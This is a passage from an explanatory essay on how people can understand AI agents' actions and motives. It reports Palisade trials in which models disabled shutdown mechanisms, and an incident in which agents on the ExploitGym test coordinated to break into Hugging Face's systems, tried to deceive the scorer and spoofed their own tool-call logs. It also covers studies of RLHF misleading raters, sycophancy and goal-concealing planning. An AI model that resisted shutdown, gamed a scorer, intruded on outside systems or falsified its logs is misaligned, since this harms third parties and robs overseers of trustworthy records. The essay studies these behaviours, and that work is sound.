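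The best reply is that a single case can show a danger even when it provides little evidence about motive. If a model disables a safety mechanism once, its developers know the mechanism can fail and should repair it without waiting for a theory of the model's intentions. Rare behaviour can matter a great deal when millions of people use the same model.

This reply justifies taking precautions, but not calling the behaviour self-preservation. Palisade's 100,000 trials are more than anecdotes, but they don't show what the models were trying to do. AI researchers do have an advantage over ape researchers such as Terrace, who studied Nim, because they can run the same model again from the same starting point with one sentence changed.

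### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, according to an early report in The Decoder, a technology news site.

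Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they judged instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the agents' work.

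The agents' actions fit both explanations. An agent could have searched private datasets for records of earlier attempts either to find solutions or to learn how the marking worked. The investigators therefore needed to read what the agents wrote. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that contained both actions and written reasoning.

#### A mistaken belief about the scorer

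The agents' messages and reasoning show why they cared so much about the scorer. ExploitGym asks agents to break into programs through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its designers estimate that this is impossible for about 30–40% of the programs. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct proof for any task without breaking into the program.

They did not think this was enough. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any proof obtained in the wrong way. They therefore looked for ways to deceive it, and by 10 July most of the messages were about this. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

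As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the proof. Someone who had only the action log would see agents that already had the correct answers break into another company's systems, apparently for no reason. The attack makes sense only if the agents held a false belief, and the evidence for that belief is in what they wrote.

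#### What the agents gave as their reasons

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had AI software analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The software could assign several reasons to each agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or private records of other attempts | 89 |
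| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents had nearly four reasons each on average, so these counts do not show which reason mattered most. When the software assigned each agent a main reason, it was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Even these categories can overlap, because an agent might have wanted the records to learn about the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

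The 100 agents also joined after the attack had begun, and their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started it. Some may have followed the others' lead. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

An agent's later actions can seem to confirm a motive but have another explanation. One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then appeared to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

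#### How sure were the investigators?

Wijk and colleagues describe their answers as preliminary and say they did not have time to inspect the classification of motives carefully. Their evidence about who did what was stronger. Their software traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them.

The software that did most of the reading was a weakness in the investigation. It ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and this analysis often reflected the point of view of the agent it was describing. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the software did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that the software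 had lied to them but could not rule it out.

The investigators also could not test their explanation by changing the situation, because OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents after the incident. If they had had access to the model, they could have given new agents the scorer's code at the start. Whether those agents still attacked Hugging Face would have helped show if they were looking for solutions or only for how the scorer worked.

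#### A log that the agents altered

Agents do not normally write their own action logs, but in this case agents disguised tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed a different command or a false result. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

Wherever Wijk and colleagues saw agents reason about altering transcripts, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, although this looks like an attempt to hide from investigators. Their searches found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. The agents also showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, which anyone with the full transcript could read, and the investigators are not sure why.

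All the disguised calls they found were small, obvious experiments. More skilful tampering would have been harder to detect, so they could not be certain they had found it all. Investigators may therefore have to establish that a log is accurate before using it to study an agent's motives.

#### From the immediate goal to its origin

Even if the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, that does not explain why they went to such lengths to pass a test. Their training may explain this, but OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to examine that question. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another.

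OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Before they published the report, METR had called for investigations into how such motives arise from training and from the conditions in which companies use agents.

### Can software identify an agent's motives?

Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI assistance. Researchers are now building general tools for this kind of work. For example, Gao and colleagues built software that uses a language model to label traces with categories from Act-ONOMY, their set of categories of agent behaviour.

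To test the categories, two of the researchers independently labelled 20 sentences that they had not used to develop them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement between the two people was 0.87 for the ten broad categories and 0.72 for the 46 subtypes. Agreement between one of them and a language model was 0.74 for the categories and 0.71 for the subtypes. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, the model and the human coder who checked agents' claims had a kappa of only about 0.19.

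Gao and colleagues' figures are encouraging, but they come from only 20 sentences, taken from research papers that describe agents. Sentences in papers have usually been tidied up for readers, whereas traces contain commands, error messages and half-finished thoughts, so good agreement on the sentences does not guarantee good agreement on traces.

The labels can still reveal patterns worth investigating. In one run, an agent changed code, wrote that testing the change would be sensible, noted that it could not run the necessary server, and submitted the work anyway. Gao and colleagues looked at 32 runs by the same agent, half of them successful. In four failed runs and one successful run, the agent recognised a limit to what it could check and then submitted. Five cases are too few to show that this habit causes failure, and the researchers say the labels need further validation before they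 are used for diagnosis.

#### A study of 345,667 runs

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used Act-ONOMY to ask whether different models have consistent styles of working. They collected 345,667 trajectories from published runs of 21 benchmarks. They then removed unsuitable runs and took a balanced sample, which left 27,803 trajectories containing 947,383 steps. They had a language model label each step by quoting the agent's exact words and assigning a category to each quotation.

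The researchers also measured the agents' language, such as how often they used emotional words. They adjusted statistically for the task and the surrounding software, and kept only features that were stable across runs of the same task, fairly consistent across tasks, and different enough between models. 79 of the 318 features remained. These formed six broader traits, which the researchers named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

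Models' descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to these traits. The correlation between the traits and models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire averaged only 0.11 in absolute value. Even "energetic" and the questionnaire's measure of extraversion, which should be closely related, had a correlation of just 0.07. Asking a model what it is like may therefore reveal little about how it will behave as an agent.

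Zhao and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of human annotators. Such a comparison can show that the model and the annotators categorise a step in the same way, but not that the category explains why the agent took the step. For example, both may label a passage "planning" without identifying what the plan was for.

The traits also describe behaviour. Saying that an agent made a long plan because it is planful is circular, since the trait summarises how much such agents plan. The trait also explains little about any particular run. The researchers kept a feature if at least 10% of its remaining variation was between models, so up to 90% could be between runs of the same model. A trait can help an observer judge what is normal for a model, but it doesn't explain an unusual run.

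Labels are more useful for explanation when they suggest an experiment. The agent that submitted its work without testing it said that it could not run a server. Researchers could give it a working server and repeat the task. If it then tested its work, the missing server was probably why it had not done so before. If not, they would have to look for another reason.

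## Can actions be made understandable, and not only seem so?

Investigators can spend days on a single incident, but most users have a few minutes to decide whether to accept an agent's work. Designers can help by changing how the agent acts or what the interface shows. But a change can make people feel they understand an agent without improving their understanding, and detecting this requires a test that measures both how well people think they understand the agent and how well they actually do.

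### Explanations with nothing in them

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published an experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the researcher gave a reason that told them nothing, "because I have to make copies".

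Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw explanations of what the algorithm calculated, and ten saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad.

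| Explanation | Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Felt they understood how it worked | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Placebo | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were too small to show whether placebo explanations work as well as real ones. But some people felt they understood the app's algorithm even though the app was a mock-up with simulated recommendations and no working algorithm.

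*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a larger experiment that also tested what people had learned. It asked 189 people to choose the best age for various imaginary Americans to claim their state pension. After each practice question, participants saw the right answer, and two of the three groups also saw an explanation. One of these groups got placebo explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The other got useful ones, which pointed out that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

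When tested without explanations, people who had earlier seen useful ones were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had seen placebos and 2.87 for those who had seen none. The useful explanations clearly beat the placebos. They also beat no explanation on the bonuses people earned for accuracy, but the difference in average error was not quite conclusive. Yet the useful-explanation and placebo groups were equally satisfied with the software that gave the explanations.

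People do not always respond well to placebo explanations. In the same study, people who saw placebos were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who saw no explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's prediction when it came with a bogus explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

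Even a genuine explanation can lower trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that people trusted a trustworthy system less when it explained its actions in full than when it gave no explanation, perhaps because the full explanation was too long or complex. A rise or fall in trust is therefore poor evidence of whether people have understood.

### Finding out that you can't explain it

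People also overestimate how well they understand everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings fell. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

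People can read a trace as a story about what the agent did, and they may be fairly good at judging whether they have followed a story. Whether the result is correct depends more on mechanism, such as how a filter changes a search. A reader who follows every step could wrongly conclude that they can explain why the answer is right. No one appears to have tested this with traces. Shymanski and colleagues cite a similar finding about AI explanations by Michael Chromik and colleagues, in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on how the system worked.

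*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to answers may make the illusion of understanding worse, because people mistake what they can look up or get from an AI for what they know themselves. A simple remedy is to have users explain what the agent did before they rate their understanding or approve its work. This takes time, so it makes more sense for a large payment than for a small edit.

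### When training rewards approval

Training, like displays, can be a source of false understanding. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then favours outputs that the second model scores highly. If people approve work that only looks right, training can favour such work.

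*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which a robot's hand is in front of a ball. The person giving feedback thinks the hand has grasped the ball and rewards the robot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the models were barely more accurate. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another.

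These results are now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. The incentive to look right still exists, but the percentages from 2024 are not a reliable estimate of the effect of ordinary training.

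Other researchers have looked for ways to weaken that incentive. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after people have seen the simulated consequences of an output, rather than while they are guessing what those consequences will be. Models trained this way were more useful to people than models trained with ordinary RLHF, and people rated them more highly in hindsight. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling what the person giving feedback believes. If developers knew that the person thought the robot was holding the ball, they could interpret the reward as approval of grasping, though some ambiguity would remain.

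Approval training may also affect what users learn by questioning an agent. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models learn to treat a challenge as a sign that their first answer was wrong. If an agent changes its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", the user can't tell from that change alone whether the agent found a mistake or simply gave in.

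### Revealing a goal and hiding it

Methods for making actions understandable can also make them misleading. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how an agent can plan with a model of what its observer believes. The agent can use this model to meet the observer's expectations or work out what it needs to explain. The book also describes how the agent can use it to conceal its goal, suggest a false one, or make its purpose clear to one observer while hiding it from another.

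Nearly the same mathematics describes showing a goal, hiding it and deceiving observers about it. A legible plan maximizes P(true goal | actions), as in the legibility formula for robot movements. To hide its goal, an agent would choose actions that keep the probabilities of several goals close together. To deceive, it would raise P(false goal | actions).

Hiding a goal can be legitimate, as when a security robot hides its route from burglars but not from guards. But observers can't tell just from how clear an action seems whether it was meant to inform or deceive them.

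In the earlier example with the old files, creating an archive folder was evidence of a backup because agents did so in 30% of backups but only 5% of deletions. Now suppose agents about to delete files also create an archive folder 30% of the time, because it reassures people. The step is no longer evidence for either purpose, so an observer's belief that the agent is making a backup should stay at 0.50. An observer who still relies on the old figures will raise it to 0.86 and be misled.

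A signal is informative only if it depends on the fact it is meant to convey. Economists and game theorists study one way to achieve this, which is to make faking the signal take more money or effort than it is worth. Another way is to have something other than the agent produce the signal only when the fact is true. A fuel gauge is useful because the fuel level moves the needle. A needle painted at "full" would be just as easy to read, but it wouldn't show how much fuel is left.

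### Actions that distinguish the goal

An agent can choose actions that fit its actual goal but not the alternatives. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this to robot arms that help people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. If two objects are close together, the user can't easily tell which one the robot has guessed.

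Their method scores each possible movement by how well it separates the guessed goal from the most likely alternative:

legibility = log P(movement | guessed goal) − log P(movement | closest alternative)

The robot then picks the movement with the highest total of λ × legibility + progress, where λ sets how much legibility matters. A legibility score of zero means the movement would be equally likely for both objects.

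In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused each attempt halfway and asked which of two objects the robot had inferred. People were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, which is close to chance, 96% with a moderate emphasis on legibility, and 99% with a strong one. Some people found the strongest version too assertive.

Fifteen other people used a real robot arm. Legible movements reduced their steering effort by 27%, but each task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). This part of the study measured effort and opinions rather than understanding, because the researchers did not stop the arm to ask people what they thought it was doing.

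They also did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. A clear movement towards the wrong object might help the user notice the mistake sooner. But the method also gives the robot more control when it is confident, so the mistake could be harder to correct.

A software agent could do something similar by listing the exact files it plans to delete before it deletes any, or by changing one row of a spreadsheet before the other thousand. Both add a step, and both help only if someone looks. The list is more reliable if the software passes that same list to the delete command, because an agent that writes the command separately might write one that doesn't match the list.

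### Giving up the ability to do harm

Sometimes the observer doesn't need to know the agent's goal, only that it will not do one particular thing. *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments* (Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan, 2026) compares two ways for a robot to show this. For example, a cleaning robot might work in a building where one room contains valuables. The robot can shut the door to that room so that it can no longer get in (preemptive commitment), or it can take a route that stays well away from the room (legible avoidance).

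Planning either behaviour involves imagining a second robot whose only aim is to break the rule. Q(x, a) is how much that second robot could still achieve after taking action a in state x. A robot that commits itself heads for a point where breaking the rule has become impossible, so Q is zero. A robot that practises avoidance chooses actions with a low Q throughout, as long as it can still do its own job well enough.

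Avoidance took up to 24 seconds to compute in the test environments, compared with less than a twentieth of a second for commitment. But commitment is possible only if the environment offers a way to rule out the harm, and two of the four test environments offered none because they had no door to close.

Thirty people then watched simulated robots, and each person saw all three kinds of behaviour. The researchers told them that an unknown person had sent each robot for unknown reasons. Their task was to protect a valuable item and stop the robot if they thought it might do damage.

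| Robot's behaviour | Overall trust, out of 7 | Suspected intent to cause damage, out of 7 | People who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient route | 4.70 | 2.40 | 4 of 30 |
| Commitment | 4.43 | 2.47 | 8 of 30 |
| Avoidance | 4.93 | 1.40 | 2 of 30 |

Overall trust did not differ significantly between the robots, but people suspected the avoiding robot of bad intentions significantly less than the other two. They stopped the committing robot most often, probably because it had to approach the valuable item to shut itself out.

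So the robot that offered the strongest guarantee looked the most suspicious. Avoiding a room is weaker evidence, because the robot can turn back later. A thieving robot could learn to take the long way round, but it could not shut itself out of the room and still steal what was inside. People can evidently prefer a signal that is easier to fake if its meaning is more obvious.

For software agents, it would make sense to set a real limit and tell the user about it. The surrounding software could remove the agent's permission to delete files before the run starts, then tell the user, "This agent cannot delete files during this task." The user would then have no reason to suspect that the agent was about to delete something. The software would also have to apply the limit to any scripts the agent runs, or the statement would be false. The drawback is that the agent would have to stop and ask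 if it turned out to need that permission. A promise from the agent not to delete anything is much weaker, because the agent could still do it.

### Status messages and logs

The surrounding software can often show users why an agent has paused or stopped. To be informative, each message should appear only when a particular event has occurred.

| Message to the user | Event that should trigger it |
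|---|---|
| "Waiting for your approval" | The software is holding a tool call |
| "Running tests, last output 8 seconds ago" | The test program has produced new output |
| "No output for 3 minutes" | The program is still running but silent |
| "The page failed to load" | The tool has returned an error |
| "The agent stopped without giving a reason" | The model has ended its turn with an empty message |

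These messages are easy to produce because the software already has most of the information. They cannot always show why an agent ended its turn, as the last message in the table states. There is little direct evidence on how much they help.

A log that the agent can't write to offers similar protection. It would have shown the missing item in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' pizza order if the software had recorded the basket's contents and not just the agent's clicks.

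One common way to protect a log is to give each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a function that gives a completely different result if any part of its input changes. If someone alters entry 12, its fingerprint and every later one will no longer match. Keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint on another machine stops an intruder from recalculating them all unnoticed.

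The fingerprints protect entries after the software has written them, but they don't ensure that the entries are true. If an agent tricks the software into recording a different command from the one that ran, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, the fingerprints will protect a false record. The recording has to happen somewhere the agent doesn't control, such as the operating system that runs the command.

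Detailed logs take up storage, can contain passwords and private messages, and are too long for most people to read. If the agent summarises the log, the user is again relying on the agent's account, so the user should see at least the important entries directly, such as deletions and payments.

### Showing guesses and failed searches

An agent often has to guess when it can't find something. A display can list these guesses and the searches that led to them, so that "youth ticket: $20" becomes "youth ticket: $20, estimated because the agent found no price".

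Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 participants lists of an agent's assumptions. Six praised the lists, and two used them to find errors. Participants also wanted to know whether a requirement was unmet because the agent had found contrary evidence or because it had found nothing. One complained that the displays without this information had conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any."

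On average, people ranked the full trace last of the four displays for overall preference but first for checking an answer. A designer who asked only which display people liked would have dropped the one they considered most useful for finding mistakes.

The evidence that listing assumptions improves accuracy is still weak, since the combined display raised confidence without a meaningful gain in correct judgements. A working system would also have to identify its own assumptions, and it would miss those that come from misreading a page. Failed searches are easier to list, because software can take many of them from the log. The log records a page that would not load or a search with no results, even if the agent's own account leaves it out.

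An agent makes many assumptions in even a simple task, and a user who has to read a list of 30 may miss the one that matters. One participant suggested listing the most important ones first. The software could estimate importance by changing each assumption and checking whether the answer changes. If the aquarium saving is the same for residents and non-residents of Washington State, the user doesn't need to know which the agent assumed.

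*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* tested explanations of why a system did one thing rather than another. People did not consistently prefer these to full explanations, but receiving them increased people's trust in the system, and in this case that trust was warranted. The researchers suggest that such an explanation may disappoint people who never considered the alternative it mentions. Someone who wonders why the agent used a reseller's website needs a different answer from someone who wonders why it guessed.

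### Are artificial delays ever justified?

Experiments have found that a short wait or a display of "thinking" can make an answer seem better, so designers have a reason to add them even when the software has nothing left to do. Whether this is acceptable depends on the delay's purpose. A useful test is whether the delay would still serve that purpose if users knew it had been added.

An email program that waits ten seconds before sending a message passes this test, because the user can cancel during the delay. An agent that pauses before a deletion also passes, as does a display that slows a rapid series of actions so that a person can follow them. Researchers may also need to delay some answers to keep a comparison fair, as compar:IA's designers tried to do with stored answers.

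A delay that exists only to make an answer seem carefully considered fails the test. It wastes the user's time and gives them false evidence of effort. A "thinking" symbol driven by a timer can also do practical harm, because it keeps moving after the agent has stalled and the user can't use it to tell a working agent from a broken one. A symbol that moves only when the model produces text or a program produces output gives the user a useful warning when it stops.

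### Testing a display

To find out whether a display improves understanding, researchers need to know the right answer for every run they show. A good test could work like this:

1. Collect runs in which the agent did the task correctly, and make faulty versions of some by planting one error in each. Include silent errors, such as a search in the wrong city, as well as obvious ones.
2. Divide participants into groups that see the new display, the existing display or a placebo. The placebo should have the same length, layout and symbols as the new display but only repeat what the user asked for.
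3. Give each participant a mixture of faulty and correct runs without saying how many are faulty, and never show them two versions of the same run.
4. Ask whether they accept or reject the result. If they reject it, ask what is wrong, so that a lucky guess does not count as finding the error.
5. Ask separately how confident they are, and record the time they take.
6. Ask some of them to explain what the agent did and predict its next step before they rate their own understanding.

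The correct runs show whether a display simply makes people reject everything, which would also lead them to catch every planted error. The placebo, which Eiband and colleagues recommend as a baseline for research on explanations, shows whether people benefit from the display's content or only from its presence. If people do better with the new display than with the old one, but equally well with the placebo, the new information has not helped them. The new display may just have encouraged them to take longer.

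#### Better judgement or a different threshold?

Suppose researchers test two displays and get these results:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs that people reject | 50% | 35% |
| Correct runs that people reject | 20% | 11% |

People catch more errors with display A but make fewer needless rejections with display B. We can compare the displays using signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they choose one answer.

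The theory assumes that every run gives the observer some level of suspicion. Faulty runs are more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the observer rejects any run above a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(faulty runs rejected) − z(correct runs rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, and negative for anything lower. The results are:

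- display A: 0.00 − (−0.84) = 0.84
- display B: −0.39 − (−1.23) = 0.84

People tell faulty runs from correct ones equally well with both displays, but their threshold for rejecting a run differs. This threshold, the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, is 0.42 for display A and 0.81 for display B, so people need to be more suspicious before they reject a run with B. If they also report more confidence with B, they have become more willing to accept runs but no better at spotting faulty ones.

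The percentage of correct judgements would not show this, because it also depends on how many runs are faulty. If half the runs are faulty, people are right 65% of the time with A and 62% with B. If only a tenth are faulty, they are right 77% of the time with A and 84% with B. B now appears to be the better display, although people's ability to find errors with either display has not changed.

Measuring d′ precisely takes a lot of data. With 24 faulty and 24 correct runs per display, as in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, a measured d′ of 0.84 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.6. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 on either side would take about 350 runs of each kind, and more if the same people judge many of them.

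### Aren't trust and comfort worth having?

Understanding may not be the only legitimate aim. A person who refuses to use a reliable agent loses its help, and one who checks everything it does may save no time. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions whether explanation has to come before trust, and argues that people may also need trust because explanation is difficult. Most passengers, for example, trust an aircraft without being able to explain how it stays up.

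This is a good reason to want people to trust reliable agents, and the example of the two displays partly supports it, because users who accept more runs can be better off even if they understand no more than before. Suppose 10 of every 100 runs are faulty. With display B, users accept 1.5 more faulty runs than with display A, but they needlessly reject 8.1 fewer. Display B is therefore better unless a missed error does more than 5.4 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

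How much people should trust an agent depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm its errors do, and a reassuring layout shows neither. If the agent got worse, the layout would look the same and people would go on accepting its work. It would be better to tell users the agent's error rate on similar tasks, so they can trust it less when it makes more errors. Aircraft passengers can likewise rely on safety records and inspectors without understanding aerodynamics.

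Comfort can be worth pursuing for its own sake. A calm layout may help an anxious user, and it does no harm if people still find as many errors. Designers should test whether they do, and should describe the result as comfort rather than understanding.

People may also be harder to reassure than the placebo studies suggest. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that people distrusted a very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation came with it. But they could see that its answers were wrong, and an agent can make errors that users can't see.

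### Won't people get used to any signal?

Another objection is that no signal stays useful, because people adapt to it. They stop reading warnings that appear too often, as with approval requests in Claude Code. They can also learn to read actions that nobody designed to be clear. The man in the tea experiment, for example, worked out the order in which the robot fetched the cups. If people eventually learn what any behaviour means, designing for legibility may seem pointless.

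Because people adapt to signals, it matters more that a signal depends on the fact it is meant to indicate. Suppose a green check mark appears beside 95% of correct results and 40% of faulty ones. Someone who sees enough results and later finds out which were faulty will learn roughly how much to trust the mark. If it appears beside 95% of both, they will learn to ignore it. But users of agents often don't find out which results were faulty, so they may trust an uninformative mark for years.

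Agents can also adapt to the check marks. If an agent's own report controls the marks, and people see them while giving feedback for training, training will reward reports that produce marks. A mark that depends on an independent test is harder to get without doing the work, although an agent may learn to do only what passes the test.

A display that works in its first week may therefore fail in its tenth. Researchers could repeat the test with the same people after a month or two of use, with new planted errors and the latest version of the agent. If d′ has fallen, people have stopped looking, or the agent's mistakes have become harder to see. Showing some of them the old runs again would help researchers tell which.
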